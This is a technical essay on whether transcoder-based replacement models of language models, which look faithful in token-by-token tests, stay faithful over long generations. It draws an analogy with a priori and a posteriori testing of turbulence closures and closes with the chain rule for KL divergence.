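# Why replacement models that look faithful token by token can fail over long generations

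## Replacement models, turbulence closures and two ways to test them

A replacement model is a copy of a trained neural network in which researchers have swapped some of the parts for approximations that are easier for people to interpret. Researchers use these models in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computation inside it. The original network is usually a language model, which takes text split into tokens (words and word fragments) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Researchers study the replacement model as a proxy for the original, so they need to know how well the two agree. They usually check this one token at a time, on text that the replacement model did not write.

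Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, built a proxy of this kind for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an openly available model. In every layer, they replaced one component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), with a sparse substitute called a transcoder. They then traced how the modified model computed single steps of written-out reasoning. A classifier given only the structure of these traces rated a wrong arithmetic step as more likely to be wrong than a right one about 92 percent of the time, compared with about 76 percent for the best competing method.

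A replacement model like this one might predict each next token of a finished solution to a maths problem nearly as well as the original does. If it is then given only the problem and writes a thousand tokens of solution, every token from the second on is based partly on its own earlier choices. After a few hundred tokens, it may be working from text that the original would hardly ever have produced, and its good score on the finished solution doesn't measure how it behaves on such text.

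As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done a long run of this sort on a language model with every MLP replaced by a transcoder and compared the result with the original. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies transcoders to an image generator that removes noise in repeated steps, but each of its explanations covers one internal feature at one step, not the whole image. Researchers who simulate turbulent fluids have dealt with a similar problem for decades and have separate names for the two kinds of test. No paper seems to have applied their distinction to interpretability, so the comparison here is an argument from analogy.

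### How a language model generates text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module and an MLP, and each of these adds its output to the vector it received. With $h_{\ell,t}$ for the vector at token position $t$ after layer $\ell$, and leaving out some rescaling steps, the computation is:

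$$h'_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell-1,t} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1,1:t}), \qquad h_{\ell,t} = h'_{\ell,t} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_{\ell,t})$$

Every component only adds to the vector, so the final state is the initial token vector plus everything the layers contributed. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the additive form lets researchers split a model's computation into separate contributions.

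Attention moves information between positions. For the current position, it computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector from every position so far, and uses the resulting weights to average those positions' value vectors. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

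After the last layer $L$, the model converts the vector at the latest position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary and draws the next token at random:

$$x_{t+1} \sim \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{W_{\text{out}}\,h_{L,t} + b_{\text{out}}}{\tau}\right)$$

The softmax function turns arbitrary scores into probabilities. The user sets the temperature $\tau$, and a low value concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. The program draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes this loop as a nonlinear autoregressive model, a standard statistical model in which each new value depends on a window of earlier ones. Here the window typically holds around 100,000 tokens.

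The program keeps the keys and values from earlier positions in a cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every token. *Cartridges* (2025) divides generation into two phases. The first fills the cache from the prompt, and the second produces tokens one by one, extending the cache each time. When a replacement model generates, the cached keys and values come from its own, slightly wrong, residual stream.

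During pretraining, a language model predicts each token of a recorded document from the document's true preceding tokens, regardless of its earlier predictions. This is called teacher forcing. A teacher-forced test of a replacement model works the same way, so the replacement model makes every prediction from text it did not write. In a free-running test, the replacement model continues from its own sampled tokens, as a model does during ordinary generation, and each such run is called a rollout.

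### Transcoders and the graphs built from them

Replacement models are used because individual neurons in a language model tend to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates a vector $h$ of the model's activations as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Many features match something a person can name. The standard training loss is $\|h - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, where $z$ lists how active each feature is and $D$ is the decoder that reconstructs $h$ from $z$. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes heavy use of features.

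An SAE describes an activation but leaves open how the model got from one activation to the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, therefore trained networks to imitate the MLP itself. A transcoder takes the MLP's input $h'$ and predicts the MLP's output:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h' + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(h') = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

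$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \|\mathrm{MLP}(h') - \mathrm{TC}(h')\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so most features are zero on any given token. The constant $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Transcoders are much wider than the vectors they work on. Those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, have 163,840 features each. Even so, replacing a single MLP with a transcoder in Pythia 160M, a small research model, raised the prediction loss to that of a version trained on a quarter of the data, according to *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025).

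A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets a feature at one layer contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, define it by

$$z_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}h'_\ell), \qquad \hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,z_k$$

where $\hat{y}_\ell$ is the attempted copy of the true MLP output $y_\ell$, and JumpReLU passes a value on only if it exceeds a threshold. They train all layers together on the loss

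$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLT}} = \sum_{\ell}\|\hat{y}_\ell - y_\ell\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,z_{\ell,i}\big)$$

Here $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ contains everything that feature $i$ of layer $\ell$ can contribute downstream, and $c$ is a constant. The tanh function levels off, so the penalty depends less on how strongly a feature fires than on whether it fires at all. Explanations become shorter because a feature need not reappear at each layer to keep having an effect. But Barez and colleagues point out that the number of decoder matrices grows with the square of the model's depth.

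In both losses, the inputs $h'$ and the targets come from the original model. Researchers run the original on a large body of text, record the inputs and outputs of its MLPs, and fit the substitute to those records, so during training the substitute never receives an input that another substitute has altered.

In clean-input replacement, each substituted layer receives the original model's activations, so the test conditions match the training conditions. In sequential replacement, each substituted layer receives activations that earlier substitutions have already changed. A complete replacement model works sequentially, replacing every MLP and keeping the original attention modules. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such a model runs its cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on "off-distribution" inputs and that errors can compound across layers. With their best CLT for an 18-layer model, the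 replacement model's top token matched the original's on about half of their test prompts.

To explain a particular output, researchers build a local replacement model for one prompt. They freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at the values the original model produced on that prompt. At each layer they also store the difference between the true MLP output and its reconstruction, and add it back as an error node. The local replacement model then matches the original's output exactly, and the effect of any feature on a later feature's input becomes linear. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph whose nodes are active features, input tokens, error nodes and candidate outputs. The strength of each edge is the activity of the source node times a fixed weight. A circuit is a small part of such a graph that accounts for some behaviour, though the term also covers subgraphs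 made of whole attention heads and MLPs. For example, Ameisen and colleagues prompted a model for the acronym of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", and the graph shows separate paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the output "DAG".

The exact match holds by construction, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues test that separately by disturbing a feature and checking whether both models respond alike. They call the degree of agreement mechanistic faithfulness. The stored errors also belong to one prompt. Getting the error for a new token requires running the original model again, so a local replacement model cannot generate text by itself. This fits the scope of most circuit work. Barez and colleagues note that current methods mostly explain one specific token, and that behaviour spread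 over many generated tokens remains hard to analyse.

### The missing term in a coarse simulation

Fluids such as air and water follow the Navier–Stokes equations. In turbulent flow, large swirls break up into smaller ones over an enormous range of sizes. A direct numerical simulation (DNS) computes all of them, which requires a very fine grid and a lot of computer time. A large eddy simulation (LES) computes only the large motions, on a coarse grid. In *Finding Closure Terms Directly from Coarse Data for 2D Turbulent Flow* (Chen, Lu and Tryggvason, 2021), a direct simulation on a grid of 2048 by 2048 points took 25 days on a single processor core. The coarse version, on 128 by 128 points, simulated the same period in under half an hour.

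To derive equations for the large motions, researchers smooth the velocity field $\mathbf{u}$ with a filter, which replaces the value at each point by a weighted average over its surroundings. An overbar marks a filtered quantity. In the form given by Meneveau (2010), in *Turbulence*, an encyclopedia article on the subject, the filtered equations read:

$$\frac{\partial \bar{\mathbf{u}}}{\partial t} + \bar{\mathbf{u}}\cdot\nabla\bar{\mathbf{u}} = -\frac{1}{\rho}\nabla\bar{p} + \nu\nabla^2\bar{\mathbf{u}} - \nabla\cdot\boldsymbol{\tau}, \qquad \nabla\cdot\bar{\mathbf{u}} = 0$$

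$$\tau_{ij} = \overline{u_i u_j} - \bar{u}_i\,\bar{u}_j$$

Here $p$ is pressure, $\rho$ is density and $\nu$ is viscosity. These are the original equations with overbars and one extra term, the subgrid stress $\boldsymbol{\tau}$. This term appears because the average of a product differs from the product of the averages. If half of a grid cell moves at speed 1 and the other half at speed 3, the average speed is 2 and its square is 4, but the average of the squared speeds is 5. The difference of 1 is the effect of motion inside the cell. A coarse simulation keeps only the average speed of 2, so it cannot calculate this difference, and researchers call the equations unclosed.

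A closure is a formula or network that estimates the missing term from the large motions alone. The classic one, published by the meteorologist Joseph Smagorinsky in 1963, treats the small swirls as extra viscosity and sets $\tau_{ij} = -2(c_s\Delta)^2|\bar{S}|\bar{S}_{ij}$, where $\Delta$ is the filter width, $\bar{S}$ measures how fast the large-scale flow is being deformed, and $c_s$ is a constant of about 0.16. Many newer closures are neural networks. Sanderse, Stinis and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Machine Learning for Closure Models in Multiscale Problems*, write the most common way of training them as minimising

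$$\|m_\theta(\bar{u}) - C(u,\bar{u})\|^2$$

where $m_\theta$ is the network and $C$ is the true missing term, computed from a detailed reference simulation. This has the same form as the first term of the transcoder loss: record what goes into the component and what ought to come out, then fit. Their notation also marks the point where trouble can start. They write $\bar{u}$ for the filtered true flow and switch to another symbol, $\bar{v}$, for the flow that the coarse simulation produces when the closure is running inside it. Training uses $\bar{u}$, while the closure in service receives $\bar{v}$.

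### A priori and a posteriori tests

An a priori test gives the closure exact recorded states and compares its output with the true missing term, without running a coarse simulation. An a posteriori test runs the coarse simulation with the closure inside it and compares the resulting flow with a reference, such as a detailed simulation or a laboratory experiment.

The first kind of test became possible when computers could simulate a small turbulent flow in full. In *Evaluation of subgrid-scale models using an accurately simulated turbulent flow*, Clark, Ferziger and Reynolds (1979) simulated the decay of turbulence like that behind a grid and checked the result against experiment. They then used the simulated flow in place of a real one to calculate the true subgrid terms, which they compared with the predictions of the closures then in use. They found the subgrid stresses "only moderately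 well modelled". *The 'Multifractal Model' of Turbulence and A Priori Estimates in Large-Eddy Simulation* credits the idea to this group and records the alternative name "Clark test". According to Meneveau and to the lecture notes of Stoll (2009), in *LES of Turbulent Flows*, the names a priori and a posteriori come from a 1988 paper by Piomelli and co-workers.

Researchers kept both tests because each has a weakness that the other lacks. Meneveau calls the a posteriori test the ultimate one for applications, but adds that its result combines the effects of the closure, the numerical method and the averaging, so the cause of a failure is often hard to identify. The a priori test isolates the closure but, according to Stoll, leaves out dynamic feedback, so the closure's mistakes never alter the flow it receives next. Chen and colleagues call it "somewhat disappointing" that success in the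 a priori test does not guarantee success in the a posteriori test.

Wu and Lele (2025), in *Addressing A Posteriori Performance Degradation in Neural Network Subgrid Stress Models*, describe the gap as a distribution shift, a mismatch between the inputs a network learned from and those it receives in use. They identify two sources. The first is present from the start, because the filter used to prepare the training data differs from the smoothing that the coarse simulation performs. The second builds up as errors accumulate during the simulation. This is close to what Ameisen and colleagues mean by "off-distribution" inputs, although they were describing changes from layer to layer rather than over time.

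### How far the two cases correspond

The table sets the parts of the two problems side by side.

| Turbulence simulation | Language model |
|---|---|
| Exact flow, from direct simulation | Original model |
| Closure | Transcoder or CLT |
| Coarse simulation with the closure inside | Replacement model |
| Time step | Token |
| Current large-scale flow | Text so far, with its cached keys and values |
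| Recorded fields | Given text, and the original model's activations on it |
| A priori test | Clean-input replacement on given text |
| A posteriori test | Free-running test |

Two differences limit the analogy. The first is that errors in a generation pass through layers as well as from token to token. While the replacement model computes a single token, the first transcoder's error alters the second's input, and so on through the layers. Attention also carries errors to later positions through the cached keys and values. When the text is given, an error that enters at layer 5 of one position can reach a later position only at layer 6 or above, so no error passes through more layers than the model has, however long the text is. Sampling removes this limit because the token sampled from the last layer's output becomes the first layer's input at the next position.

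A common interpretability test therefore has no exact counterpart in the table. Researchers replace all the MLPs at once and measure next-token predictions on given text, so the layers receive disturbed inputs but the text is undisturbed. This test is more demanding than an a priori test because it includes the feedback between layers, but it omits the feedback through the text.

The second difference is purpose. Engineers build a closure to forecast, because the exact simulation takes too much computation, so a closure that ruins the forecast has failed. Researchers build a replacement model to explain the original model, which is already available to write the text. The replacement might explain one step correctly even if its own rollouts go wrong after fifty tokens. It might also write fluent text through internal steps that the original does not use, in which case a good rollout would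 be misleading.

Free-running tests seem largely irrelevant to a claim about why a model produced a particular token on a particular prompt, and interventions on that prompt are the better check. The tests are much harder to dismiss when the claim is about something that takes hundreds of tokens, such as how a model carries an intermediate result through a long calculation. The model keeps receiving its own output during such a process, and teacher-forced tests never feed the replacement model its own output.

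## What happened when accurate closures were put into simulations

### A readable formula that matched the stress

Some turbulence researchers, like interpretability researchers, want a substitute that a person can read. One way to get one is equation discovery, in which a program searches a long list of candidate terms for a short weighted sum that fits a record of the quantity to predict. Jakhar, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Closed-form Equations for Subgrid-scale Closures from High-fidelity Data*, tried this on two-dimensional flows. They ran direct simulations of forced turbulence in three settings and of convection, where a fluid heated from below turns over, in three more. They smoothed the recorded fields, calculated the true subgrid stress and gave the program 546 candidate terms built from velocity derivatives. They used a hundred snapshots, though a single one gave practically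 the same answer.

With every common filter except one that cuts off sharply at a chosen scale, the program returned the same kind of formula. For forced turbulence it was

$$\tau_{ij} \approx \frac{\Delta^2}{12}\sum_k (\partial_k\bar{u}_i)(\partial_k\bar{u}_j)$$

where $\partial_k$ stands for the rate of change along direction $k$. This formula is the nonlinear gradient closure, which turbulence researchers had derived by hand in the 1970s. The derivation is short enough to give for one velocity component $u$ that varies along one direction. Smoothing over a width $\Delta$ with a box or a matching Gaussian, and expanding in a Taylor series, gives

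$$\bar{u} = u + \frac{\Delta^2}{24}u'' + O(\Delta^4)$$

Applying the same rule to $u^2$, and separately squaring the expression for $\bar{u}$, gives

$$\overline{u^2} = u^2 + \frac{\Delta^2}{12}\big((u')^2 + u\,u''\big) + O(\Delta^4), \qquad \bar{u}^2 = u^2 + \frac{\Delta^2}{12}u\,u'' + O(\Delta^4)$$

The terms in $u\,u''$ cancel on subtraction, which leaves

$$\tau = \overline{u^2} - \bar{u}^2 = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}(u')^2 + O(\Delta^4) = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}(\bar{u}')^2 + O(\Delta^4)$$

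If the speed rises evenly from 1 to 3 across a cell, the slope is $2/\Delta$ and the formula gives 1/3. The true value is also 1/3, because the average squared speed is 4⅓ and the square of the average speed is 4.

This derivation doesn't use the equations of motion. Jakhar and colleagues point out that the same steps work for the product of any two smoothed quantities, even random ones. The formula describes what smoothing does to a product, so its close match with the recorded stress is unsurprising. The match is little evidence that the formula would affect a flow in the right way.

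The stress predicted by the closure formula correlated with the true stress at about 0.99 in forced turbulence and usually somewhat lower in convection. But every coarse simulation that used the formula became unstable, in all six settings and on every grid tested. Fine ripples appeared and grew until the simulation blew up. Zanna and Bolton had the same problem in 2020 with a similar formula for ocean turbulence, and got stable runs only by weakening the formula's output.

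### The energy that the formula did not move

The subgrid stress exchanges energy between the large motions and the small ones. At each point, the rate of transfer from large to small is

$$P = -\sum_{i,j}\tau_{ij}\bar{S}_{ij}, \qquad \bar{S}_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\partial_j\bar{u}_i + \partial_i\bar{u}_j)$$

Where $P$ is positive, the small motions drain energy from the large ones. Where it is negative they return some, which researchers call backscatter.

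For the nonlinear gradient closure in two dimensions, $P$ is zero at every point. To see why, call the velocity components $\bar{u}$ and $\bar{v}$, and write $a = \partial\bar{u}/\partial x$, $b = \partial\bar{u}/\partial y$ and $c = \partial\bar{v}/\partial x$. The fluid cannot be compressed, so $\partial\bar{v}/\partial y = -a$. Substituting the closure into the definition of $P$ gives

$$P = -\frac{\Delta^2}{12}\Big[a(a^2+b^2) - a(a^2+c^2) + (b+c)(ac-ab)\Big] = -\frac{\Delta^2}{12}\Big[a(b^2-c^2) + a(c^2-b^2)\Big] = 0$$

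In the real flow, energy passes in both directions, at different places and times. The closure therefore misses this exchange completely, even though it reproduces the stress almost perfectly. This can happen because $P$ depends on how the stress lines up with the deformation of the flow, and a correlation computed separately for each component of the stress does not measure that.

Jakhar and colleagues call the missing transfer the likely reason for the instability in forced turbulence. It is probably not the whole explanation, since a closure that moves no energy should not add any either. It also doesn't explain the instability in convection. There they smoothed only in the horizontal direction, $P$ was not zero, and the closure often reproduced it with a correlation above 0.95, but the runs still became unstable. They found that the closure was weak at reproducing the return of potential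 energy to the large motions, where the correlation fell as low as 0.15 in one case.

The case for the energy explanation became stronger when a repair based on it worked. Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh (2025), in *An Analytical and AI-discovered Stable, Accurate, and Generalizable Subgrid-scale Closure*, kept the same search method and expanded the list to 930 terms, including some that depend on the flow's recent history. They also changed the criterion for choosing a formula. It now had to reproduce the energy transfer, in both directions, as well as the stress. The search returned the old closure plus one more term:

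$$\tau_{ij} \approx \frac{\Delta^2}{12}\sum_k (\partial_k\bar{u}_i)(\partial_k\bar{u}_j) + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{12}\right)^2\sum_{k,l}(\partial_k\partial_l\bar{u}_i)(\partial_k\partial_l\bar{u}_j)$$

The added term is the next one in the same Taylor series, and the result contained no history terms. According to the paper, anyone could have derived the added term decades earlier, but researchers had largely abandoned gradient closures in favour of stable ones and did not know what was wrong with this gradient closure.

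The new formula's stress also correlates with the true stress at about 0.99, so the usual a priori score hardly distinguishes it from the old formula. Energy transfer does distinguish them, because the new formula transfers about 62 percent of the true amount on average. Its simulations stayed stable over long runs as long as the grid was fine enough to capture 80 percent of the flow's enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid is spinning. The old formula failed at every resolution. Adding a third term from the series raised the transfer to about 78 percent but did not improve the simulations. Energy transfer was the more informative a priori measure here, but it stopped predicting the outcome once the closure was good enough.

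### Why the Smagorinsky closure runs stably

By contrast, the Smagorinsky closure is inaccurate, yet engineers have run simulations with it for decades. The correlation between its predicted stress and the true stress is usually below 0.5. In *Consistent data-driven subgrid-scale model development for large-eddy simulation* (2024), Huang, Leung and colleagues measured its relative error in three-dimensional forced turbulence as 0.928, where a closure that predicted no stress at all would get 1.

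The poor match comes from an assumption in the formula. It takes the stress to be aligned with the deformation of the large-scale flow, and according to Prakash, Jansen and Evans (2021), in *Invariant Data-Driven Subgrid Stress Modeling in the Strain-Rate Eigenframe*, the two rarely are. The same assumption makes the closure safe. Putting $\tau_{ij} = -2(c_s\Delta)^2|\bar{S}|\bar{S}_{ij}$ into the expression for energy transfer, with $|\bar{S}|^2 = 2\sum_{i,j}\bar{S}_{ij}^2$, gives

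$$P = 2(c_s\Delta)^2|\bar{S}|\sum_{i,j}\bar{S}_{ij}^2 = (c_s\Delta)^2|\bar{S}|^3 \geq 0$$

The closure can drain energy from the large motions but can't add any, and the drain grows with the cube of the deformation. Where ripples form, the flow deforms strongly and the closure removes energy faster, so the ripples die down. Researchers also tune the constant $c_s$ until the total drain is about right. Prakash and colleagues give 0.17 as a workable value for forced turbulence but note that it works poorly for other flows.

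This kind of stability has drawbacks. *Physics-Constrained Neural Closure for Lattice Boltzmann Large-Eddy Simulation* (2026) reports that in simulations with a closure of this type, the distribution of energy transfer has almost no negative values, so backscatter is missing. Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh found that such closures drained too much energy in the flows they tested and missed the extreme vortices. Scale-similarity closures, by contrast, return energy well but do not drain enough of it, according to *Accurate deep learning sub-grid scale models for large eddy simulations* (2023).

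*Approaching the optimal closure* (Agdestein and Sanderse, 2026) uses the field's standard names for the two aims. A functional closure is meant to reproduce the energy drain, and a structural closure is meant to reproduce the stress. A transcoder is structural, because its training loss compares its output with the MLP's output entry by entry. The Smagorinsky closure completes long runs even though its stress is only slightly more accurate than assuming zero stress, so a good rollout doesn't show that a closure's stress is accurate.

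### Networks with the same score and very different simulations

Nobody can show in two lines of algebra that a neural network closure transfers no energy, so Wu and Lele looked for the source of the problem by training many similar networks and changing one thing at a time. Their data were five snapshots of forced turbulence and four of channel flow, all from a public database of direct simulations. Each network had about 24,000 adjustable parameters. They put the networks into two solvers (programs that step a coarse simulation forward in time) that use different numerical methods.

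Among other changes, Wu and Lele varied the filter used to prepare training data. Researchers usually smooth the detailed simulation with a box filter, which takes a plain average over a small cube. The coarse solver's own smoothing is a side effect of the grid and the numerical method, so its exact form is unknown. A network trained on one filter may therefore fit that filter's peculiarities. Wu and Lele trained some networks on data smoothed in two or three different ways, choosing filters that resemble common solver behaviour without copying either solver.

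They also reduced the set of inputs, leaving out two quantities built from squares and cubes of the velocity gradients. Higher powers magnify any mismatch. If a gradient is 10 percent too large, its cube is 33 percent too large.

| Filters in training | Inputs | A priori error | Simulation error, first solver | Simulation error, second solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Full | 0.751 | 18.87 | 32.58 |
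| Box, with extra normalisation layers | Full | 0.750 | 5.56 | 9.50 |
| Box and one other, chosen for each solver | Full | 0.772 and 0.755 | 4.00 | 11.93 |
| Three filters | Full | 0.759 | 4.58 | 14.22 |
| Box | Reduced | 0.751 | 4.34 | 7.56 |
| Box and one other, chosen for each solver | Reduced | 0.758 and 0.757 | 3.68 | 10.97 |

Lower values are better throughout. The a priori error is the relative error in the predicted stress on held-out data. The simulation error is the sum of the differences in energy between the coarse flow and the smoothed reference at each scale. The sums for the two solvers cover different ranges of scales, so the last two columns are not comparable with each other.

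The networks in the first two rows differ only in a few internal rescaling steps and have almost identical a priori errors, but their simulation errors differ by a factor of more than three in both solvers. In the worse runs, energy built up in the smallest motions the grid could represent. In channel flow, the network in the first row failed, producing a choppy, unphysical velocity field, while a network trained on two filters followed the reference closely.

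With the full inputs, a second filter removed most of the excess error. Using the reduced inputs without the second filter also removed most of it. Adding the second filter to the reduced inputs had much less effect, and in the second solver it somewhat increased the measured error. Wu and Lele conclude that the shift in the inputs is the larger problem and that the shift in the stress itself is secondary. Their results are consistent with this, but they give only one figure for each network, so the smaller differences may not mean much. They also warn that their error measure over-penalizes closures that drain too much energy.

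None of these networks was especially accurate, with correlations with the true stress all between 0.63 and 0.67. The study therefore shows that the a priori score could not be used to tell usable closures from unusable ones, not that excellent closures failed.

### A less accurate network that did better

A priori scores can also rank closures in the wrong order. In *Neural network-based closure models for large-eddy simulations with explicit filtering*, Benjamin and Iaccarino (2024) compared two networks in slow channel flow, both trained on smoothed direct simulations. One network received the deformation of the flow at a single grid point, and the other also received it at 18 neighbouring points. The 19-point network was clearly more accurate on recorded data.

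In the coarse simulation, the single-point network predicted the average velocity much better than the 19-point network, which did worse than a simulation with no closure. The paper attributes this to luck. On the coarse grid, the single-point network's error happened to offset the solver's error. Two results support this explanation. The single-point network lost its advantage on a finer grid, where the solver's errors are smaller, and the 19-point network had been better all along at predicting the fluctuations around the average.

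To fix this, they applied the same filter during the simulation that they had used to prepare the training data. This limits the solver's errors and keeps the inputs closer to those the network was trained on. They retrained both networks to work with the filter. On recorded data, the single-point network's energy drain now had a correlation of 0.85 with the true drain, and the 19-point network's had 0.99. This time the 19-point network also did better in simulation. Histograms of the deformation showed that the inputs in the filtered simulation were now distributed much as in the training data.

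One drawback of the remedy is that the filter has to be wider than the grid spacing, so the closure must account for more of the flow. Benjamin and Iaccarino also restricted both networks to draining energy, never returning it, because simulations in earlier work had diverged when networks predicted the stress directly. The a priori test therefore became a good guide here for closures that already had this restriction, which is also the Smagorinsky closure's main safeguard.

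### What the training data left out

Even with an exact closure, a coarse simulation would drift from the true flow, because the solver replaces derivatives with differences between neighbouring grid points, and these are noticeably inaccurate on a coarse grid. Huang and colleagues measured this effect in forced turbulence by running a coarse simulation with 64 grid points per side alongside a direct simulation with 256. They gave the coarse simulation the true subgrid stress and measured the extra correction it needed to follow the smoothed flow from the direct simulation. When they smoothed the flow only lightly, this correction was locally about as large as the effect of the stress. With heavier smoothing it shrank but did not disappear.

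They then trained two small networks. One learned only the subgrid stress, and its simulation soon blew up. The other learned the stress together with the missing correction, and its simulation kept a steady energy. Only the second network received the typical speed of the turbulence as an input, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the correction.

In a later paper, *Consistency requirement of data-driven subgrid-scale modeling in large-eddy simulation* (2025), Huang, Leung and Bae describe the missing part as a combination of ordinary numerical error, the error from exchanging the order of smoothing and differentiation, and the interaction between these errors. They report that including it in training made simulations more stable and improved the energy at each scale. They also find that learned closures make the mismatch worse than conventional formulas do.

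Training a network to account for the solver's errors does not always work. *Neural networks for large eddy simulations of wall-bounded turbulence* (2023) describes a network trained this way that was still unstable in flows near walls. Benjamin and Iaccarino add that numerical error is harder to learn than the stress, and that a network that has learned it is tied to one solver. Another option is to train the closure inside a running simulation, which *Neural Network for Subgrid Turbulence Modeling for Large Eddy Simulations* (2025) describes as more stable but says takes more computation.

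Closures that score well a priori sometimes also perform well in simulations. Agdestein and Sanderse compared three network designs at many sizes, and as the networks grew, all three levelled off at the same accuracy in both kinds of test. They traced the a priori limit to the inputs, because no closure that uses only the velocity gradient at a single point could do better. Jakhar and colleagues cite a deep network for two-dimensional turbulence that correlated with the true stress at more than 0.95 and also ran stably and accurately. Its designers had trained it on essentially the same squared error that produced the unstable gradient formula. A closure with a high a priori score or a squared-error loss can therefore still succeed or fail in simulation.

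### The causes, and how far they carry over to language models

These studies point to three causes of failure: shifted inputs, wrong energy exchange, and interaction with the solver's errors. The causes overlap, since the solver's errors also shift the closure's inputs. They apply to language models to very different degrees.

The problem of **shifted inputs** carries over best from turbulence simulations to replacement models. Errors from lower layers change the input to each later transcoder, and in a free-running test, so does the altered text. Interpretability researchers can measure this shift at every layer by running the original model on the same text. Turbulence researchers lack an equivalent check because there is no exact description of the smoothing inside a coarse solver.

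The comparison between simulated flows and language models is weaker where the model picks a token. If the replacement model draws the same token that the original would have drawn, the next position starts from exactly the right token vector, and only the cached keys and values carry the earlier error forward. A simulated flow has no step that removes small errors in this way. The reduced inputs that helped Wu and Lele also have no obvious equivalent in a transcoder, because it reads the whole residual stream at its position rather than a short list of chosen quantities.

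**Wrong energy exchange** has no direct counterpart in language models, because text has no conserved energy. A language model's rescaling steps also limit the size of the vectors its components receive, and the softmax always produces valid probabilities, so a replacement model is unlikely to blow up the way a simulation does. It would more likely fail in less obvious ways, by repeating itself, losing track of a calculation or stopping too early. Researchers also have no equation for which quantity must balance, so they cannot derive a check like $P$ from first principles.

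A weaker version of the point still holds. The transcoder loss sums squared errors over all entries of the output vector, without giving extra weight to errors that strongly affect later layers. Two transcoders could therefore have the same loss even if one of them pushes the model slightly towards ending its answer at every token. The gradient closure shows how much a score of this kind can miss. We would need to test real transcoders to know whether they have such a fault, because we can't infer it from the turbulence results.

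**Interaction with the solver's own errors** has no strict counterpart, because the replacement model keeps the original's attention modules and does not run on a coarser grid. But the lucky cancellation that Benjamin and Iaccarino found could carry over. For example, an error from the transcoder at layer 5 might partly offset one from the transcoder at layer 9, so a more accurate transcoder at layer 5 could make the complete replacement model worse. Researchers could check this by upgrading one layer at a time and measuring the whole model after each change.

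Sampling settings are a language model's closest equivalent to a choice of solver. A low temperature hides errors in the probabilities of less likely tokens, while a higher one lets those errors affect the text. A replacement model might therefore stay accurate at one setting and drift at another, much as the same network closure gave different results in two solvers. Reports of free-running results should include the sampling settings used.

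## How small errors per token add up over a generation

A language model draws its text at random, so comparing an original model with its replacement means comparing two probability distributions over whole texts. Call the original $P$ and the replacement $Q$, and fix a prompt. A standard measure of the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over texts that $P$ writes, of the logarithm of how much more probable each text is under $P$ than under $Q$:

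$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right]$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes its value.

### From one token to a whole text

Both models write one token at a time, so the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prefix before it. The logarithm turns the products into sums:

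$$\log\frac{P(x_{1:T})}{Q(x_{1:T})} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{P(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{Q(x_t\mid x_{<t})}$$

Now average over texts from $P$. For each $t$, hold the prefix fixed and average over the next token, which gives the divergence between the two next-token distributions. Then average over the prefixes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

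This is the chain rule for KL divergence, which holds exactly even when the tokens depend on each other and the errors are large.

The chain rule also gives a way to estimate the divergence between $P$ and $Q$ over a whole generation. We sample texts from $P$, run $Q$ on them, add up the divergences at every position in each text, and average the totals. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, prove that this estimate is correct on average and never noisier than the usual one, which uses only the probabilities of the sampled tokens and can be negative. The test is teacher-forced on $P$'s samples, so it requires no text generated by $Q$.

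A teacher-forced test on web text measures something else, because people wrote the prefixes. The increase in prediction loss on such text isn't a divergence, because it would be negative if $Q$ predicted the text better than $P$ does.

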